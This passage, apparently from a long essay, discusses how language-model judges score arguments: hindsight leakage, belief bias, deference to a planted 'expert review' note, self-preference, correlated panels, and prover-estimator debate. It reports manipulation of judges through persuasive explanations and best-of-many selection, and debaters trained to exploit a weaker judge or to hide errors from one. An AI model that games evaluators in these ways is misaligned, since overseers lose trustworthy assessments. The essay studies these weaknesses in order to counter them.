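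*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) shows where such instructions fail. Models told to assume an earlier cutoff changed their answers about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when the later fact just affected the answer. For example, a model told to assume a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Asking for a prior for the drug is also an indirect question, since the trial affects the answer but the question isn't about the trial.

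In that study, reasoning models did better on the indirect questions, with success rates of 48% to 72% compared with 13% to 20% for two ordinary models. This seems to conflict with the forecasting result. One possible explanation is that a model can work out the expected Olympic year from the four-year cycle, but can't work out the answer to a forecasting question in the same way. Any change of answer also counted as a success, so the study doesn't show that a model can recover the right probability.

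The wording of the instruction makes some difference. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its date. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a filtered set of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%, which still left a third of the answers wrong. Asking it to think step by step lowered its accuracy to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up events after the cutoff.

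### Hiding the evidence

If a model knows E only because the prompt mentions it, we can get its answer without E by sending a fresh copy of the model a prompt that omits E. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. The log odds of "yes" differed by 3.85 on average. When they included race and gender but asked GPT-4.1 what it would have answered if it hadn't known them, the average difference from its answers to the prompts that omitted them grew to 9.24. The instruction therefore made its answers less like those it gave when it really didn't know.

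For the same reason, a scorer should ask for likelihoods without revealing that E happened. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set out a test for this in models that compares two calls. One asks for the probability of an outcome in advance, and the other reveals the outcome and asks for a prediction "from the situation alone". The average difference between the two answers measures how much the outcome leaks into the estimate. If knowing the trial's result raised the drug's likelihoods from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.85 and 0.35, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to about 2.4.

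Redaction can't remove what a model learned in training. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of models, each trained from scratch on text up to a given year. A model whose training text ends before the trial could supply a prior that excludes it. But each was trained on only about 100 billion tokens, so its prior might be poor even if it is uncontaminated. A base rate is simpler where one exists. If 30% of similar drugs turned out to work, the scorer can use 0.30 as the prior without eliciting one from the model. This resembles the usual Bayesian treatment that Demski describes in *Problem of Old Evidence*, in which one pretends that all the hypotheses were there from the start.

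Likelihoods are easier than priors to protect from what the model already knows, because they can be about a kind of case instead of a particular one. For example, the answer to "How often do small trials of useless drugs report improvement?" is the same whether or not the model remembers a particular trial. Sprenger makes a similar point about statistical hypotheses, which assign the data a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone has observed. General relativity doesn't have a comparable set of similar cases.

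### Learning that the hypothesis explains the evidence

Garber's answer to the historical question is that Einstein already knew how Mercury moved (E), but learned in 1915 that his theory (H) entailed it. Standard Bayesian theory can't represent this discovery because it assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Garber therefore treats "H entails E" as a separate statement that can have a probability below 1. He proves that in infinitely many probability assignments, E is certain and learning that H entails E still raises P(H). This shows that such support is possible, but not when it occurs.

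Garber's proposal can be used as a prompt without requiring the model to forget the trial. Suppose the model's probability of 0.63 that the drug works already takes the trial into account, and someone then shows that the drug's chemistry predicts an improvement of the size reported. If such a demonstration is available for 60% of drugs that work and 30% of drugs that don't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 0.77. But the proposal helps only if the connection is new to the model. The problem returns if the model has already read the demonstration, as every large model has read that relativity explains Mercury's orbit.

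Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson broadened it in 2015. They replaced "entails" with "adequately explains" and added a second statement, that H's best rival explains E. This suits everyday arguments, which rarely involve strict entailment. Eva and Hartmann later found a gap in the conditions, which allow H to become *less* probable when one learns that H explains the evidence and its rival doesn't. They suggest using a single statement instead, A, that H is the only available hypothesis that accounts for E. If an argument changes the probability of A to P*(A), the new probability of H is

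P*(H) = P(H|A) × P*(A) + P(H|not A) × P*(not A)

In the drug example, let A be the claim that no other available explanation, such as a placebo effect, accounts for the improvement. If P(H|A) is 0.9, P(H|not A) is 0.45 and P(A) is 0.4, then P(H) is again 0.63. An argument against the placebo explanation that raises P(A) to 0.8 raises P(H) to 0.81. A scorer can ask a model that knows the trial for all of these probabilities, which makes this the most practical of the philosophical replies for scoring. However, it requires two more conditional probabilities from the model, and nobody appears to have tested whether models give good ones.

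Sprenger's own solution combines Garber's with Howson's. He imagines a scientist who understands the theory but doesn't know all the observations, and proves that, under three conditions, learning the entailment makes H more probable for that scientist. Pregel objects that Einstein wasn't such a scientist, since he knew about Mercury all along. Using Sprenger's solution as a prompt also means asking the model to play someone who knows less than it does. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that most replies from open-weight models playing a character used information the character couldn't have perceived, even though most of the models could correctly identify what the character perceived.

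Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Howson himself later gave up the counterfactual approach. In 2017 he argued that solutions like Garber's cannot work and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has an answer. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* calls the solutions proposed by Sprenger and by Hartmann and Fitelson "either unsound or under-motivated".

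### Arguments that bring no new facts

Many arguments, most clearly mathematical proofs, only draw out what follows from facts the reader already accepts. A logically omniscient reader would give a theorem a probability of 1 before seeing its proof, so the proof would score zero. Garber thinks logical omniscience is an absurd standard. In his view, not knowing the first prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

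A scorer can avoid this problem by treating the argument's existence as the evidence. Let C be "someone produced an argument for H that the model finds convincing". P(C|not H) is the probability that someone would have produced such an argument if H were false. It depends on the author's skill and motives, the subject, and how easily the model is convinced.

Suppose P(C|H), the probability of getting a convincing argument if the claim is true, is 0.9. For a proof that a computer has checked, P(C|not H) might be 0.001, so the likelihood ratio is 900 and a prior of 0.3 rises to above 0.99. For a talented columnist who can argue either side, P(C|not H) might be 0.8. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the same prior rises only to 0.33. If the columnist tries and fails to produce a convincing argument, the failure counts against the claim, because a ratio of 0.1/0.2 halves the odds.

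A convincing argument is also weaker evidence if its author chose it from several attempts. If one attempt yields a convincing argument 30% of the time for a true claim and 10% of the time for a false one, the likelihood ratio is 3. If the author makes ten independent attempts and publishes the best, the chances become 97% and 65%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Language models make it very easy to produce extra attempts.

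P(C|not H) is fairly easy to measure, unlike a likelihood for a single historical event. One can collect arguments for claims known to be false and count how often the model finds them convincing, much as Wu does with readings of sources. This gives every argument in a class the same score, but checking individual steps and including the results in C would recover some of the detail. If the columnist's argument rests on the drug trial, and the trial already has its own score, the score for C should count only what the reasoning adds.

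### Heuristic estimators

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) focus on the content of an argument instead of who produced it. They want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess that can change as arguments are added. The estimator treats two things as independent until an argument shows how they are related.

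Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². But if x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. This argument doubles the estimate without adding any new observation. Assuming independence would also give infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. Noticing that one of any two consecutive numbers is even reduces the estimate to zero for pairs above 2 and 3.

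A valid argument can make an estimate worse, which is a problem for the natural approach of scoring an argument by how much it changes the estimate. The argument about odd numbers, taken alone, doubles the default twin-prime estimate. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes works in the other direction, and all the known corrections together give about 1.3 times the default. A scorer that rewarded arguments for bringing the model closer to the truth would therefore penalise the argument about odd numbers, although it is valid.

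Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Among them, its estimate should not change when irrelevant arguments are added or when arguments are repeated or rearranged. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Even a successful one would apply to formally defined quantities, and few newspaper arguments are about such quantities. But the requirements about irrelevance, repetition and order are good tests for a language model. For example, one can give it the same arguments in a different order, or with one repeated, and check whether its probability changes.

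## Is a model that grades arguments with its own beliefs reasoning in a circle?

An argument score is calculated from the model's own judgments, so a high score may only mean that the model already assigned the conclusion a high probability. Suppose a user wants to know how well an essay argues that a minimum wage law reduced employment. If the essay scores high because the model already rated that claim as probable, the user will mistake the model's existing opinion for new support.

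Nobody can judge an argument without relying on some beliefs, so an objection to using any beliefs at all would disqualify every assessor. A model has to know something about trials, for example, to estimate how often a useless drug would do well in a small one. A score is circular only to the extent that it changes with the model's opinion of H itself while the evidence stays the same. By this definition, the difference measure and the log ratio are circular whenever the model supplies the prior. The log likelihood ratio doesn't contain the prior, so it appears to avoid this circularity.

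### An opinion can hide in the likelihoods

It isn't safe, because the likelihoods are the model's judgments too, and suitable likelihoods can reproduce any opinion. For a prior π and a posterior q, both strictly between 0 and 1, the ratio that leads from one to the other is

likelihood ratio = [q/(1−q)] / [π/(1−π)]

To move from even odds to a probability of 0.9, a model needs a likelihood ratio of 9, such as 0.9 to 0.1. A model that swaps those two likelihoods ends at 0.1. Both sets of numbers follow the rules of probability, so a coherence check can't show which model is biased.

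The rules of probability do prevent a coherent model from treating both results of a trial as support for the drug. If a report of improvement supports it, a report of no improvement must count against it. But a scorer usually asks only about the result that happened. A model could therefore choose likelihoods that favor the drug after either result, and nobody would notice the inconsistency because nobody would see both sets.

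A fairly natural mistake would produce this bias. Suppose a source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth about a drug, and an unreliable one reports "it works" half the time regardless. The likelihoods of "it works" are 0.75 if the drug works and 0.25 if it doesn't, a ratio of 3. Someone who doubts the drug should also trust the source less after this report, and Bayes' rule gives the revised chance that the source is reliable. The mistake is to put that revised chance back into the likelihoods, which counts the prior twice:

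| Prior that the drug works | Chance the source is reliable, after the report | Ratio with that chance put back in | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 4.8 | 3 |

The believer scores the report four times as high as the sceptic, on a measure that has no prior in it.

### Do models judge arguments by their conclusions?

Psychologists call it belief bias when people accept a bad argument because its conclusion is plausible, or reject a good one because its conclusion isn't. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models for this bias by asking whether the conclusions of 160 short arguments followed from their premises. In one, the conclusion that cars have engines is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises that cars need oil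 and that everything with an engine needs oil. Twelve models did better when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but it was less than 2 points in the strongest models and as high as 46.9 in the weaker ones.

The largest gaps may instead come from a tendency to call arguments invalid. Many of the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues classed the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. By their counts, a model that called every argument invalid would be right on 78% of the cases where logic and plausibility agreed and 26% of the cases where they conflicted. This 52-point gap would count as "belief bias" even if the model had no beliefs.

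A more relevant test for likelihoods is whether a model can work from an assumption it thinks is false, since estimating P(E|not H) can require a model that believes a drug works to suppose that it doesn't. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models mark answers against an answer key, then replaced the right answer in the key with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have got by rejecting every answer. On a set of general knowledge questions, the drop nearly disappeared when the new key contained the model's own mistaken answer, so the models could evidently follow a key when they agreed with it.

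Newer models and models that reason did much better. GPT-5's accuracy on the science questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B's fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but that of a version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Marking answers against a key is simpler than estimating a likelihood, though, so even GPT-5's result doesn't show that it can set aside its belief about H when estimating how often a useless drug would do well.

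In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of 100 specific points about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Before reading a debate, judges were given instructions containing either a true or a false general belief about the technology. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% after the debate for those given the true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% for those given the false one. People who agree about the likelihoods should move in the same direction after the same evidence, whatever their priors. These two groups moved in opposite directions, as if each had its own likelihood ratio.

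However, the models were instructed to hold these beliefs, so a model that kept one may just have been following the instruction. The pattern also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The human judges, who started with their own opinions, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, measured the opinions of four debating models on 145 moral and other disputed questions. The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeats, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. But they didn't measure those beliefs, and one side of a moral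 question may be easier to defend. The missing measurement also weakens the finding about persuasion. Models often share opinions, so a debater that argued for its own view may have won because the judge held that view too.

### Biases that resemble belief bias

A judge can also be biased towards someone else's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code and query databases to check whether another AI system had finished a task. They added a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work, and gave the expert the opposite verdict to the one the judge had reached without the note. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely but still failed the work. When the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, in about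 70% of cases they had found the right answer and then deferred to the note.

An expert's opinion is evidence, so a judge that hasn't checked the work should give it some weight. Deferring after a decisive check is harder to defend, but it is closer to sycophantic updating than to belief bias, because the false belief came from the note. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful reversals, in which the note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%. As with a user's opinion, it is safer to keep earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

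Models also give more credit to answers that appear to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models each option of a multiple-choice question, either as the model's earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the option appeared as the model's own, depending on how confidence was measured. The average covers all four options, three of them wrong, so the effect depends on who seems to have given the answer, not on whether the model believes it. Calibration was better when the answer came from the user. A model that extracts an argument and scores it in the same conversation may therefore rate its own paraphrase too generously.

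Brown and colleagues also cite Panickssery and others (2024), who found that models recognise and favour text they wrote themselves. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), however, Gemini rated its own texts on political topics 0.45 points less even-handed than two other judges did.

Reading a judge's reasons won't reliably expose any of these biases. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels giving a text's date or author shifted two models' verdicts, but neither model ever mentioned the labels in its explanations. A judge can also list the right considerations and then ignore them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence on each side of a claim before giving a verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a one-sided verdict on 33 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 23 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. Computing the score from the separate judgments keeps the judge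 from ignoring what it listed, but this only helps if those judgments are fair.

### When a circle is harmless

Human assessors have the same problem. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. Each group thought the study favouring its own view was better conducted, even though the researchers had varied which method was paired with which result. We still think people can judge arguments, since they ask others, check predictions, and sometimes change their minds.

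Jonathan Vogel gave an example of clearly bad circular reasoning. A driver called Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Nearly all of them agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but they disagree about why.

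William Alston argued that some circularity of this sort is unavoidable, because we can't show that our senses are reliable without using them. He thought our trust in them could still be justified. If he is right, the fault in Roxanne's reasoning can't just be that she relied on the gauge. Michael Titelbaum faults her test, which he calls a "no-lose investigation" because no reading could have counted against the gauge. A gauge always agrees with beliefs copied from it, so the likelihood of agreement is 1 whether or not the gauge works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the agreement is no evidence that the gauge works.

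By this standard, asking a model whether its own score is reasonable is as useless as Roxanne's test. Using a model's knowledge of drug trials to score a trial report avoids this problem if a different report could have lowered the model's opinion of the drug and an outside result could show the model to be wrong. One can check the first condition by adapting the death penalty experiment, giving the model the same trial with the opposite result in a separate conversation and asking how well the researchers ran it. If the rating depends on the result, the model's opinion of the drug has probably influenced its judgment of the evidence. Checking the second condition requires information from outside the model.

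### Letting the reader supply the prior

The simplest remedy is to let each reader enter their own prior and use the model only for likelihoods. The result shows how the argument should change that reader's opinion, and the model's probability for the whole claim doesn't enter the calculation directly. This removes the circularity from the prior, but the model's beliefs still affect the likelihoods. For a drug with a prior of 0.3, the biased ratios in the table above would give posteriors of 0.34 from the sceptical model and 0.67 from the believing one, while the correct figure is 0.56.

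Stating the two likelihoods in words, along with the score, makes them easier for a reader to dispute. Someone who reads "a useless drug would do this well in 5% of small trials" can object or look up the rate, which is harder with only a score of 2.8.

### Checking against known answers

Cases with known answers are the best remedy, because they can show that the model is wrong. The most useful cases are claims on which the model's opinion was mistaken, since a belief-biased scorer and an accurate one give different scores there. With enough of them, one can fit

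log likelihood ratio = a + b × truth + c × prior log odds

where "truth" is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, and the prior is the model's own. If the arguments bring information that the prior didn't already contain, c should be close to zero. A clearly positive c means that, among equally true claims, arguments score higher when the model already agreed.

Even a small labelled set can reveal a large bias. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that model judges accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. At exactly 96% and 25%, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is valid by a likelihood ratio of only 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3, while a rejection divides those odds by about 6. They used a small set of human labels to model the bias and correct for it.

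It is better to keep the labelled cases out of the prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a set of cases with mostly acceptable answers raised a judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while a set with mostly unacceptable answers left the rate close to that consensus. The study had only one set of each kind per dataset, so the asymmetry is uncertain, but the cases clearly became another source of bias.

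As with calibration, good results on claims with known answers may not carry over to disputed claims, where a model may have much firmer opinions.

### Panels of models

If one model is biased, asking several and taking a vote might cancel the bias, but only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and on two similar tasks. The number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth is roughly

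n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. On the first task ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the items. The same calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, depending on the task, so this is one respect in which comparing the models with human assessors makes the models look better than they are.

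Another panel, the 21 judge configurations that labelled product data in *SynthAVE* (2026), was similarly worth only about 2.6 independent votes, though it did outperform each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from Qwen3 models. Going from one answer to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

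Letting the judges discuss a case can make their answers worse. In the 2026 debate experiments, Carro and colleagues had panels of seven judges deliberate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A scorer that uses a panel should therefore mix model families and collect each judge's likelihoods separately. Even a mixed panel will unanimously confirm an opinion that every model picked up from the same web pages.

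### Arguing both sides

Another test needs no answer key. A capable model writes the best argument it can for a claim and the best it can against it, and the scorer grades both. If the scorer assigns a probability near 1 to both conclusions, even though they contradict each other, its scores on that subject mean little.

Two high scores aren't always a fault, since there can be strong evidence on both sides of a question. But strong evidence for a false claim should be rare. If H is false, the average likelihood ratio over all possible results is

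Σ P(E|not H) × P(E|H)/P(E|not H) = Σ P(E|H) = 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. Since either the claim or its negation is false, a single argument for each side should give both sides ratios of 20 or more on at most 5% of questions. A scorer that exceeds this limit over many questions has likelihoods that are too extreme. If the writer tries ten arguments on each side and keeps the best, the limit rises to 50%, so a long search makes the check nearly useless unless the score accounts for the search.

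A more elaborate version breaks each argument into small steps and has the scorer judge each step without seeing the conclusion. Other AI systems compete to find pairs of high-scoring arguments with contradictory conclusions, and people revise the scoring rules until such pairs are hard to find. The rules need restrictions, because a rule that rejected every argument for one side would never produce a contradiction. Hiding the conclusion is easy in a mathematical proof but much harder with a likelihood, because the model has to be told which hypothesis to assume.

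A biased scorer can pass the both-sides test for the same reason. If a model gives high scores to every argument that the minimum wage law reduced employment and low scores to every argument that it didn't, the search finds no contradiction. The test detects scorers that will accept any argument, not scorers with fixed opinions.

### Prover-estimator debate

In AI debate, two systems argue about a question and a judge's decision serves as their reward in training. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into many subclaims and hiding the error where nobody can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol, first published in 2025, that is meant to prevent this:

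1. A prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and commits itself to the estimate being wrong in a particular direction, too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches a question that a person can answer.

The estimator's probabilities only need to be ones that the prover can't distinguish from correct ones. Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims and one of them is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can find out which. The true probability of each subclaim is either 0 or 1, so an estimator that gives every subclaim 0.99 is wrong about all of them. But the prover can't tell whether any particular estimate is too high or too low, except by luck. The estimator can still reject the whole argument, because 100 probabilities of 0.99 imply one false subclaim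 on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. For an honest prover to win, its argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. If an argument is right only when 100 independent subclaims are all true, it has a 37% chance of being right if each subclaim has a probability of 0.99, and a 90% chance if each has a probability of 0.999. The protocol rejects arguments that depend on such small differences, even correct ones. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier version's definition of stability.

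In principle, this is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because an opponent gains by finding mistakes in the estimator's beliefs. But the opponent has to be able to detect the mistake. If the prover and the estimator are copies of one model with the same false belief, neither will challenge it. A person supplies the final answers, and that person's bias would also pass into the result. The proof applies to systems trained to play this game well, so it gives no guarantee for a scorer that takes likelihoods from an ordinary model and has no opponent.

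### Arguments written to raise the score

Once people know that a model scores arguments, some will write to get a high score. The simplest method is to generate many versions of an argument and submit the one that scores best. Suppose the random error in a log likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 0.42, about the same as in the earlier simulation of the drug trial. Among a hundred worthless arguments, each with a true ratio of 1, the highest log ratio will average about 1.05, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.9. The drug trial's ratio was 4, so picking the argument with the largest upward error can make a worthless argument score nearly as well as the trial.

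Writers can also exploit errors that aren't random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct, with and without an explanation supporting the answer:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
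| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and on average did not clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. Deliberate persuasion, using 41 techniques, worked no better than a plain justification. Generic filler did not make the judges more accepting, so they were responding to specific support for the answer. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. Most of the others were more likely to accept a claim when given a fluent argument for it, whether or not the claim was true.

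A writer who knows what the scorer believes has a further advantage. In the 2025 debate study, Carro and colleagues described the judge's personality to the debaters and let them choose which side to defend. The debaters often abandoned their own opinion for one the judge would like. An essay writer can't always change sides, but can choose premises that the model already rates as probable and leave out those it rates as improbable.

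Training automates this search. Carro and colleagues cite two recent results. Wells and others (2026) trained debaters against a weaker model judge, which improved accuracy on mathematical problems but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and others (2026), however, found that training with debate led to less exploitation than a standard method that uses AI feedback. An opponent who can point out such tricks seems to help, which fits the reasoning behind prover-estimator debate.

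Likelihoods measured on ordinary arguments stop being valid once writers adapt to the scorer. Suppose ordinary arguments convince the model three times as often when the claim is true as when it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If optimised arguments convince it 90% of the time for true claims and 80% for false ones, the ratio falls to 1.1. Whoever runs the scorer has to repeat the measurement on arguments optimised to convince it, and again whenever the writers improve.
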